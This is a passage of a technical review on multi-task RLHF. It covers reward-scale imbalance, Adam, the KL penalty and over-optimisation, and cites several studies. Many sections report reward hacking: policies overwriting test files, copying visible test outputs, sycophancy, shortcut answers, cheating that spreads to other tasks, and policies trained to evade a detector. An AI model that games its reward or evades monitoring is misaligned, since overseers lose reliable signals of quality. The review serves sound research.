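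One fix is to estimate each prompt's average from several answers to it, as GRPO does. With a fixed total number of answers, however, more answers per prompt means fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a given baseline, this tradeoff never lowers the gradient's variance and can raise it. In its measurements, sampling eight answers per prompt gave noisier gradients than spreading the same number of answers over more prompts, especially when the prompts came from several domains. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues therefore blend the prompt's average with the batch average, giving the batch average less weight when prompts differ more. With four answers per prompt, their formula would give the batch average a weight of only about 15% in the two-task example.

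### Why Adam does not correct the imbalance

Developers rarely apply the gradient directly. The usual optimiser is Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) writes the update as

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

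where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If all rewards double, so do $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and the step stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023) gives the exact conditions: the factor must be the same at every training step, and $\epsilon$ must be zero.

Under Adam, the tasks' relative reward scales still affect which way each weight moves, because Adam rescales the gradients only after they have been added together. Suppose that for a single weight, task A's gradient is +4 and task B's is −1. The sum is +3, and Adam turns it into a step of roughly standard size in A's direction. Doubling both tasks' rewards gives +6 and the same step. Multiplying only B's rewards by four gives a sum of zero, so the weight stays where it is.

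In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) analyze image models with a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. They show mathematically that under Adam, a constant factor on one task's loss cancels in that task's head, which receives no other gradients, but not in the shared body. A language model has no separate heads for chat and coding, so the tasks share nearly all its weights. Weights that only one task uses, such as an expert module that processes almost nothing but code, would be an exception. Keeping separate Adam averages for each task would cancel the factor everywhere. This improved on ordinary Adam in almost all their tests, but it would require storing two more numbers per weight for every extra task.

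The best measurement of how much Adam helps comes from forecasting. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict three sine waves, the largest ten times the scale of the smallest. Each wave supplied a third of every batch, but squared error in the original units gave the largest wave 100 times the weight of the smallest. With plain gradient descent, the network learned the largest wave about 50 times as fast as the smallest. With Adam, it reached a set accuracy after about 10, 20 and 105 steps, from the largest wave to the smallest, so it still learned the largest about ten times as fast. When the error was computed on rescaled targets, the network reached that accuracy on all three waves in about 10 steps.

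The three waves also had different frequencies, but a second experiment, with plain gradient descent, separated the effect of scale from that of difficulty. Stepka and colleagues gave each of eight real datasets the larger scale in some runs and the smaller in others. The network learned seven of the eight faster at the larger scale, and the average error over all of training was 27% lower. This is supervised learning with a known target, so the exact factors won't carry over to RLHF, but the gradients add up in the same way.

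In forecasting, the model eventually learns the smaller waves too, because the gradient from the largest wave shrinks as its error approaches zero. Similarly, with a pass/fail reward, the advantages are zero once every answer passes. A learned reward model has no such limit, so task A's gradient can stay large as long as the policy can find answers with higher scores, and the policy may still not have learned task B when training ends.

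With Adam, the noise from a bad offset also slows learning on both tasks. If noise makes up most of the gradient, as it often does, it also makes up most of $\hat v$. In the two-task example, replacing the tasks' own averages with the batch average raises the mean squared advantage over the batch from about 2.1 to 6.1. That makes $\sqrt{\hat v}$ about 1.7 times as large, so the useful part of each step shrinks by around 40% on both A and B.

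### A narrow spread means slow learning

If B were the only task, its narrow spread would be easy to fix. Apart from the change in the KL penalty's strength relative to the reward, quadrupling the learning rate would exactly offset scores that are four times too small, and Adam would make this correction automatically. Neither works in a mixture, because both rescale A's updates along with B's.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit for individual prompts. For rewards between −1 and 1, the expected gradient on a prompt is at most

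$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of an answer and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. When $\sigma_r$ approaches zero, so does the gradient, even if the average reward is terrible. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam doesn't help, since it rescales the batch's gradient as a whole and leaves the contribution of low-spread prompts negligible.

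They tested this with PPO and Adam on seven text-generation datasets, using mostly programmed measures of quality as rewards. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the starting model's answers were nearly all equally bad. On one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning reached an average reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04, while supervised training on example answers before reinforcement learning gave 0.54. To check whether sampling error was the cause, they also ran small classification experiments in which they could compute the gradient exactly. The models still learned extremely slowly on examples with little spread in reward.

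Supervised training worked because the policy began to produce some good answers, which the reward could then distinguish from bad ones. It would help less on a task like B if the policy already produces both good and bad answers but the reward model gives them nearly the same score.

That situation is closer to the one in Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which uses learned reward models. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

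$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

with the variance measured at the start of training. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. If the policy trained on B alone, the variance would be a sixteenth of A's and the bound 2.5 times as high. That is a minimum, and the simple rescaling argument gives a slowdown of four times.

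In the experiments, a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM stood in for people, and its scores served as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order of the answers. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward model, using an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the rewards but doesn't divide by their spread. The language model trained on the perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly, even by ArmoRM's own scores, than those trained on less accurate rewards. After one pass through the prompts, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in its own reward and 0.83 with the increase in true reward.

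These reward models had already been put on a common overall scale, but they differed in how well they separated the answers this policy gave to a prompt. A shared reward model can have the same trouble on one task. Even after developers normalise its scores over all prompts at once, the scores for answers on task B can still be bunched together. A wide spread only speeds up training, however. With longer training on the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. A narrow spread is harmless if a task's answers really are about equally good, because then there is little to learn.

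### Large gradients without large rewards

If reward scale were the whole explanation, GRPO would treat all tasks equally, because it normalises each group's rewards. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, show that it does not. They trained three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion, on two mixtures of tasks:

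- four domains: programming contests (Code), reaching a target number by combining given numbers (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH), and questions about financial reports (FinQA);
- three kinds of mathematics: the hard problems of DeepScaleR, the somewhat easier ones of MATH, and basic arithmetic.

All tasks used the same programmed reward: 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a correct answer. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task, and the policy generated 16 answers per prompt.

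Noise makes a gradient look longer than it is, so Wu and colleagues split each batch in two and multiplied the gradients of the halves together, which cancels independent noise on average. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient was up to 15 times as large for Code as for MATH, and up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other mathematics tasks. Without squaring, the ratios are about 3.9 and 5.7. The gap between Code and MATH was therefore nearly the same as the gap between A and B, even though the reward scales here were equal.

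A task's larger gradients do not necessarily mean that the model is learning more from it. Wu and colleagues compared the average training reward just before and just after several points in training. Code had the largest gradients of the four domains but some of the smallest gains in reward. Of the mathematics tasks, arithmetic gained the least in the second half of training, when it was nearly solved, but still had the largest gradients.

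They offer an explanation from convex optimisation. For a well-behaved loss $f$ with minimum $f^*$, two constants $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe how gently and how steeply it can curve, and

$$2\mu\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{f-f^*}\;\le\;2\beta.$$

The squared gradient therefore tracks the room left for improvement within one task, but not necessarily across tasks, because each task has its own constants. For example, if two quadratic losses are the same amount above their minimum values but one is 33 times as steeply curved, its squared gradient is 33 times as large.

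None of the ordinary training statistics explained the imbalance. Within each task, the average size of the advantages tracked the size of the gradient, but FinQA's gradients were much larger than MATH's even when their advantages were the same average size. Neither accuracy nor prompt length showed a consistent pattern across tasks. FinQA had the longest prompts and large gradients, while arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients in its mixture.

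The covariance formula allows for other causes. GRPO fixes $\sigma_r$, but $\sigma_{d_j}$ and $\rho_j$ can still differ. Arithmetic problems are also very similar, so the gradients from different prompts may point in the same direction and add up, while those from varied competition problems may partly cancel. Normalisation itself may also contribute. If all 16 answers to a coding problem are wrong and one also has the wrong format, the rewards differ by only 0.1, but GRPO scales them to the same standard deviation as rewards that differ widely. The policy then gets a large update about formatting, even though correct formatting can add at most 0.1 to its reward. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

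In a further experiment, they sampled tasks with large gradients more often. The chance of choosing task $i$ rose with its gradient,

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\|g_i\|/\eta)}{\sum_j\exp(\|g_j\|/\eta)},$$

with a minimum of 10% for every task. A lower temperature $\eta$ favours large gradients more strongly, and the main runs used 0.01. If large gradients marked the tasks with the most to gain, average accuracy should have risen.

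| Model | Task mixture | Equal sampling | More samples for large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Four domains | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3B | Four domains | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Four domains | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3B | Mathematics | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3B | Mathematics | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Mathematics | 69.7% | 66.0% |

The average fell in five of the six cases. On the larger Qwen model, Code rose from 49.2% to 50.7%, but Countdown dropped from 59% to 53%. Most of these differences could be due to chance. At a temperature of 0.1, the sampling was almost identical to equal sampling, yet Llama's average on the four domains was 2.9 points lower, and only one difference in the table is larger. The experiment gives no reason to favour large-gradient tasks, but it doesn't show that favouring them is harmful, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it is.

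It also doesn't show that the original imbalance did any damage, because the study did not include a run with the large gradients scaled *down*. Uneven progress can have other causes. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) argues from simulated control tasks that hard tasks need more data than an equal split gives them. The gradient measurements come from the last attention block only, although a check of the first and middle blocks of the smaller Qwen model gave the same ranking of tasks. Because every reward was a programmed check, the study cannot show how large the imbalance would be with a learned reward model.

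With a learned reward model that isn't normalised, the two kinds of imbalance would multiply. Suppose the ratio of 3.9 between Code and MATH still held. If Code also had the wide scores of task A and MATH the narrow scores of task B, Code's gradients would be about 15 times as large as MATH's. If Code had the narrow scores and MATH the wide ones, the two imbalances would almost cancel, and normalising the rewards would make the gradients less equal.

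## Why is one task exploited while others improve, and can the damage spread?

A task with a wide reward scale gets larger updates. The wide scale also weakens the KL penalty on that task, so the policy can move further from the reference model than on other tasks. How much harm this does depends on how soon the task's reward stops tracking quality, which also varies between tasks. The damage can spread to tasks whose rewards are sound, although most of the evidence for this comes from programmed checks rather than learned reward models.

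### Wide scores weaken the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the policy's average score minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. Rearranging it gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy has no influence on the first term, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. The scores enter it only through $r_\phi/\beta$. Multiplying every score on a task by $c$ therefore has exactly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$ on that task.

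Take tasks A and B from the previous section, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the scores under $\pi^*$ have the same spread, but their mean is higher by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad\text{at a divergence of}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the average score rises by 4 points on A and by 0.25 on B. The divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is 2 on A and 0.125 on B, so it is 16 times as large on A. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one would produce the same divergence with about 19 answers on A and fewer than two on B.

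Now suppose that one in a thousand of the reference model's answers contains a trick that fools the reward model, and that on both tasks these answers score four standard deviations above the average. The reward model makes the same mistake on both tasks, relative to the spread of its scores, but the optimal policy exploits it far more on task A, where 29% of answers contain the trick, compared with 0.6% on task B.

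PPO usually includes the penalty in the reward, so dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number scales both together and leaves the imbalance in place. GRPO normally rescales only the rewards. In the same idealised setting, it would raise the average score on both tasks by $1/\beta$ standard deviations, with a divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$.

The same problem occurs in training without a KL penalty. In the simplest model of training, each step multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. After $n$ steps, the policy equals $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1/(n\eta)$. Stopping early thus works like a KL penalty, and it restrains the policy less on the task with more widely spread scores.

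A hard limit on the divergence does not loosen in this way. Xu and colleagues multiply each answer's reward by

$$\max\left\{1-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\;0\right\},$$

which reaches zero when the log-ratio reaches $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$, however high the reward was. They also choose the limit task by task. It is loose for mathematics, coding and instruction following, where precise checks back up the reward model and the policy needs room to explore, and strict for general chat.

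### Rewards go wrong at different points

A weak penalty does no harm if higher scores reliably predict higher quality. For example, if an answer's true quality $u$ and its score $r$ were jointly normal, the optimal policy would change average quality by $\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)/\beta$. Weakening the penalty would then always raise average quality, as long as better answers tended to score higher. Hacking can occur only if higher scores stop predicting higher quality among high-scoring answers, for instance because the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Such answers are rare under the reference model, so the preference data may contain few of them.

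An invented example shows how the scale and the breakdown combine. Suppose that raising the average score by $s$ standard deviations changes true quality by $s-s^2/2$ on both tasks. Quality then peaks at $s=1$ and is back where it started at $s=2$. Since $s=\sigma/\beta$, the results for three penalties are:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Change in quality on A | Change in quality on B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.22 |
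| 1 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| 0.5 | −4.00 | +0.50 |

The best penalty for A gives B less than half of its possible gain, while the best penalty for B ruins A's performance. At $\beta=1$, B improves but A does not, even though A's average score rises by four points.

On real tasks the breakdown also comes at different points, so the task with the widest scores isn't necessarily the first to get worse. If quality on B changed by $s-2s^2$, it would peak at a quarter of a standard deviation, and with $\beta=1$ B would lose all its gain, as A does. Developers can measure the spread of the scores before training, but to find the breakdown they need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

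Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation of learned reward models in 2022, and Moskovitz and colleagues studied it with several reward models in 2023. Xu and colleagues cite the 2023 study for the view that using one stopping point for all tasks can lower performance across them, because each reward model has its own flaws.

In more recent experiments, the point at which reward and true performance separated varied by task. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used PPO with learned reward models in three settings and compared the two measures during training. In the setting that tested sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), they rose together for a long time before separating. In a setting where answers tended to grow too long, true performance peaked early and then declined. In coding,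 the two measures separated soonest and most abruptly, when the policy learned to exploit visible tests.

The coding result is harder to interpret than the other two. According to the paper's description of the curves, true performance fell below the starting model's. But in its main results for the same Llama model, PPO raised the share of problems solved on held-out tests from 31.6% to 37.1%, while the share of answers that gamed the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. Whether the policy got worse depends on which of these measures counts as the goal.

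The best evidence from a single mixed training run is from ByteDance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO on mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks. The source of the reward depended on the task:

- Verifiers, such as a sandbox that runs code, checked the answers on some reasoning tasks.
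- Where a correct solution was available, as in mathematics, a generative reward model (a language model trained to compare two answers) compared the policy's answer with it.
- On tasks such as creative writing, the generative reward model compared the policy's answer with the best of several answers from the model before reinforcement learning. A Bradley–Terry reward model had picked that best answer.

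Test scores rose throughout training on tasks scored by a verifier. On tasks with a correct solution for comparison, they rose until about step 2,800. On tasks that relied entirely on learned preferences, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Stopping at step 2,100 would have meant that the coding tasks missed nearly half of a 4,000-step run, but continuing made the creative writing worse.

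Reward scale can't be the main reason here, because the generative reward model's scores all ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning as good as the comparison answer. For about 90% of a large set of newly collected prompts, the answers scored above 0.5. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the comparison answers, and that hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

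It is less certain that the type of reward caused the difference, because each type was used on different tasks, and creative writing differs from coding in much more than its reward. The paper is also inconsistent about mathematics, which it lists in one passage among the abilities that rose and then declined but describes in another as improving steadily. A cleaner experiment would train a model on the same task twice, once with a verifier and once with a learned reward.

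Shen and colleagues responded by training first on coding prompts alone, then gradually adding mathematics, and only then using the full mixture. This order is meant to make the model good at tasks with reliable rewards before the learned rewards begin to fail. On the smaller model, coding performance passed the ordinary run's plateau within 1,000 steps.

The overall benefit was small. Shen and colleagues combined the new order with a filter that kept the 10% of new prompts on which the policy's answers had scored lowest, after normalising the scores within each domain because their distributions differed. On the harder test set, the larger model scored 34.0 with ordinary training, 35.1 with the filter, and 35.4 with both the filter and the new order. The order of the tasks added about one point each on coding and on science and mathematics, but almost nothing elsewhere. Ordering also doesn't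 correct the learned rewards, so the policy would still exploit them in a long enough final stage.

### A collapse in coding

The most dramatic case of using one learned reward for every task is a baseline that Xu and colleagues trained for comparison with their own method. They merged the preference data for helpfulness, safety and user engagement and trained a single reward model on it. They then ran PPO for 600 steps on prompts from chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety. The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and a short period of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

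The table compares this model before and after PPO. AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended answers to users' requests, IFEval tests how well the model follows precise instructions, GSM8K and MATH test mathematical problem solving, and MBPP and HumanEval test the writing of short Python programs.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8% | 24.3% |
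| IFEval | 75% | 81% |
| GSM8K | 88% | 91% |
| MATH | 44% | 46% |
| MBPP, no examples in the prompt | 51% | 0.2% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% |
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 15% | 0.6% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% |

Nearly everything improved except coding without examples in the prompt, where the trained model solved about two of MBPP's 974 problems and one of HumanEval's 164. Users mostly write prompts without examples.

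With four worked examples in the prompt, however, the same model programmed about as well as before. It probably still knew how to write the code but no longer presented it in a form that the tests could run. Earlier scores support this explanation. Before PPO, the model scored 15% on HumanEval without examples and 70% with them. When Xu and colleagues continued from that same point with DPO, the first score rose to 59% while the second stayed at 70%, so the score without examples evidently depends heavily on presentation. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues print no answers from the collapsed model.

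*RLAR* describes a very similar case in which the researchers did read the answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, code, translation and chat together, and tried several rewards. With one off-the-shelf learned reward model for all the tasks, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32% to zero, while accuracy on MATH rose from 20% to 36%. With two other learned reward models, GSM8K accuracy also fell to zero and MATH accuracy rose even more. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer after a row of hash marks, and the MATH prompts asked for it in a box. *RLAR* reports that the policies had started putting every answer in a box.

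These policies could still do arithmetic. The same starting model reached 95% on GSM8K when the mathematics reward was an exact match with the right answer, so even its original 32% must have reflected formatting more than ability. Since GRPO evens out the reward scales across tasks, differences in scale can't explain the collapse. A reward model that gives little weight to the required markers lets the policy adopt whichever format is convenient.

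### Was it reward hacking?

Xu and colleagues describe the loss of coding performance as severe reward hacking. But they plot only benchmark scores during training, not the reward on coding prompts. If that reward also fell, the cause was a conflict with the chat task, not hacking.

Their appendix does show that the learned reward could favour bad code. One prompt asked for a function that recognises perfect cubes. An answer that listed cubes from memory, some of them wrong (it has 2,163 where it should have 2,197), scored 1.80. An answer that computed a root scored 0.96. The appendix labels the second answer high quality, but it is also wrong because it uses Python's integer *square* root and so rejects 27 and 64. The example shows that the scores did not track correctness, though not quite as the appendix presents it.

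On a mathematics problem in the same appendix, a wrong answer scored 4.75 and the right one 4.59. The helpfulness reward model covered both mathematics and coding, and even the higher-scoring coding answer received almost three points less than either mathematics answer. This is consistent with a large offset between the two tasks' scores, but two problems are far too few to estimate one.

The collapse also doesn't show that sharing a reward model caused it. Xu and colleagues' full method avoided the collapse, but it also used judges that rejected failing code, a different optimiser, bounded rewards and separate settings for each task. The fairest test would be to run PPO with separate reward models and change nothing else.

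When Xu and colleagues removed only the judges from their method, coding without examples declined after about 180 steps, much as it had under PPO. This run still used separate reward models for safety and engagement and bounded every reward between 0 and 1, so neither merging those reward models nor a few enormous scores was necessary for the collapse. However, chat and coding still shared the helpfulness reward model, so the run can't show whether a reward model trained on code alone would have done better.

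The continued DPO run used the same preference data and still scored 49% on MBPP without examples, which suggests that the data alone did not destroy the format. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps sampling new ones and reinforces those the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in the data.

### How a weak reward can hurt a well-rewarded task

In *RLAR*, putting answers in boxes suited one set of mathematics problems but ruined the answers to another. Damage can also spread between tasks with entirely separate rewards, because the tasks still share the policy's weights.

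*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2025) describes such a case in training models that answer questions about images and video. The team used GRPO and gave each domain its own verifier. Some verifiers are rules, and others are language models that compare the answer with a reference. For one experiment, the team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics but not those for miscellaneous questions about single and multiple images.

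On the single-image questions, the policy altered its answers in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On the multiple-image questions, it found shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly failed to catch. After step 150, the reward on science and mathematics stopped growing, although the verifier for those tasks was sound. The overall benchmark score declined, and scores on three science and mathematics benchmarks (MMMU, MathVista and AI2D) dropped sharply.

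The team concludes that one weak verifier can make training collapse in every domain, but the curves support a more modest claim. They come from a single run with two weak verifiers, so they don't show which one did the damage. The reward on science levelled off at step 150 rather than crashing, and it might have levelled off even without the weak verifiers. A second run with the same science data but without the weakly verified questions would settle most of this.

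The policy's science benchmark scores fell, but its reward on science prompts did not, which suggests that it had not lost its knowledge of science. The benchmark questions may instead have resembled the miscellaneous image questions closely enough to trigger the same shortcuts. In other pilot runs, a policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity problem with a speed very close to that of light. Some language-model verifiers accepted such answers, but these answers would not match a benchmark's answer key.

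Competition for updates is another possible cause. When half of a group's answers pass the verifier by using a shortcut, GRPO has a clear signal to reinforce it, and nothing ensures that the resulting weight changes help with science. Those updates stop only when the shortcut works every time or never. By then the policy may have moved far from its starting point, especially without a KL penalty, which the team's recommended recipe omits.

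The same report also finds that training on one domain often helps the others, and that training on all of them together helps more. Bad effects probably carry over through the shared weights too, so a developer who adds a poorly verified task to get this transfer risks harming performance on the other tasks as well as the new one.

### Does hacking itself generalise?

Besides particular shortcuts, a policy might learn a general strategy of looking for whatever the reward fails to check. It could then hack tasks it was never trained on.

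*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) was an early test of whether reward hacking spreads between tasks. The researchers repeatedly sampled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets with exploitable rewards and trained the model on the high-scoring ones. Its rate of hacking on datasets held out of training rose to 2.6 times what it had been.

The most informative recent reinforcement learning experiment is in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a policy on the Countdown number game, set up as a small programming project with two files. The policy can find an expression that reaches the target number, or it can cheat by editing the problem or the file that tests the solution. The reward depends only on whether the test passes. A separate check, which never affects training, determines whether the expression solves the original problem.

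When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Several then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and two cheated in more than 80% of their answers at the peak. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data for one of these two and repeated the reinforcement learning, its cheating stayed near zero.

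Khalifa and colleagues tested for transfer by giving the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests each. Another language model checked for solutions that merely reproduced the expected outputs. These made up 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. In Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

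The models cheated differently on different tasks. In the number game, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model nearly always overwrote the test file, whereas cheating on HumanEval involved copying values from the visible tests into the solution. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a general disposition to cheat rather than a single technique.

Part of the increase may reflect worse programming rather than more cheating. The cheating rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests. If training on a number game made a model worse at ordinary programming, it would produce fewer honest passes, and the share of cheats would rise even if their number stayed the same. But this makes it hard to explain why reducing the reward for cheating during training on the number game lowered the Instruct model's rate on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%. The reward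 for cheating on one task therefore affected how often the model cheated on the other.

These rewards were programmed tests, and both tasks involved code. Beigi and colleagues used learned reward models and found transfer between less similar behaviours, for instance from gaming tests to agreeing with users' mistakes. However, they had also trained those policies to evade a detector, which may have encouraged a general habit of deception.

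Other studies use supervised fine-tuning, so they show that hacking *can* generalise but not that reinforcement learning would teach it. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models were trained on low-quality answers that over-optimised a stated metric on 35 low-stakes tasks. They then exploited reward functions they hadn't seen and hacked a chess program. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread from nearly harmless hacks to ones that require serious harm.

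Whether hacking spreads seems to depend on the model and its earlier training as well as on the flaw in the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack them only very slowly through reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Khalifa and colleagues got substantial transfer in Qwen models, but only after seeding them with examples of cheating.

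Some evidence from inside the models suggests that hacks on different tasks have a common basis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses steering vectors, directions added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Vectors derived from hacking on coding problems also reduced hacking on 400 prompts unrelated to code. However, the experiment included other vectors tailored to the new prompts, so not all of the reduction came from transfer.

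None of these experiments tested whether widening the range of scores on one task increases hacking on another. A shared reward model would plausibly make this spread more likely. Suppose a policy learns on a task with a wide range of scores that a confident tone earns high reward, and starts using that tone in its code. If unit tests determined the reward for code, the tone would earn nothing, and any answer that sacrificed correctness for it would lose reward. A shared reward model may well score the confident code higher too, which would reinforce the habit on both tasks.

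## What goes wrong with extreme reward scores?

The policy learns most from the highest-scoring answers, but their scores are the least reliable guide to quality. These scores are high partly because the answers are good and partly because the reward model overrates them. Stricter selection makes the overrating worse. When several tasks share a reward model, most of the extreme scores come from the task with the widest spread of scores.

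### Picking the best answer

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected lead over the average is

$$a_n\sigma,\qquad a_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,f(z)\,F(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $f$ and $F$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This comes to about $1.77\sigma$ for 16 answers, $2.51\sigma$ for 100 and $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000.

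Now write the score as true quality plus error, $r=u+\xi$, and assume that the two are independent and normal. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid r]=\mathbb{E}[u]+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}[r]\big).$$

If half the variance in scores is error, an answer's quality is on average only half as far above the mean as its score. On task A, where scores have a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 3.5 points above the mean in score but only 1.8 in quality. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are 5.0 and 2.5. Choosing from more answers therefore still improves quality, but it also increases the overestimate.

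Scores also rank answers less accurately once the lower-scoring ones are removed. In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all answers, but only 0.32 among answers that score more than two standard deviations above average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that with normal errors this correlation falls to zero as the cut-off rises, even though average quality keeps increasing.

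The share of score variance that comes from error can differ between tasks, and it can be large even when the scores are widely spread. Suppose error makes up 80% of the variance on task A and 20% on task B, whose standard deviation is 0.5. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores 3.5 points above the average on A and 0.9 above it on B, but the expected gain in quality is 0.7 on both.

The shrinkage isn't inevitable. When error and quality have covariance $c$, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula replaces the fraction above with

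$$\frac{\sigma_u^2+c}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2c}.$$

This equals 1 when $c=-\sigma_\xi^2$, which holds if each score is the best available prediction of quality. A reward model that gives conservative scores could meet this condition on answers like those it was trained on, but optimisation produces different kinds of answers.

That may be why real results are worse than the formula predicts. With independent normal errors, quality can only rise with the score. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and found that true reward rose and then fell with both best-of-$n$ selection and PPO. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model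 beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

Errors at the top matter most because the optimal policy weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta=0.1$ gives about the same divergence as picking the best of nine answers. The top tenth of answers by score then gets 63% of the probability, and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. A reward model that misjudges only poor answers would therefore do little harm.

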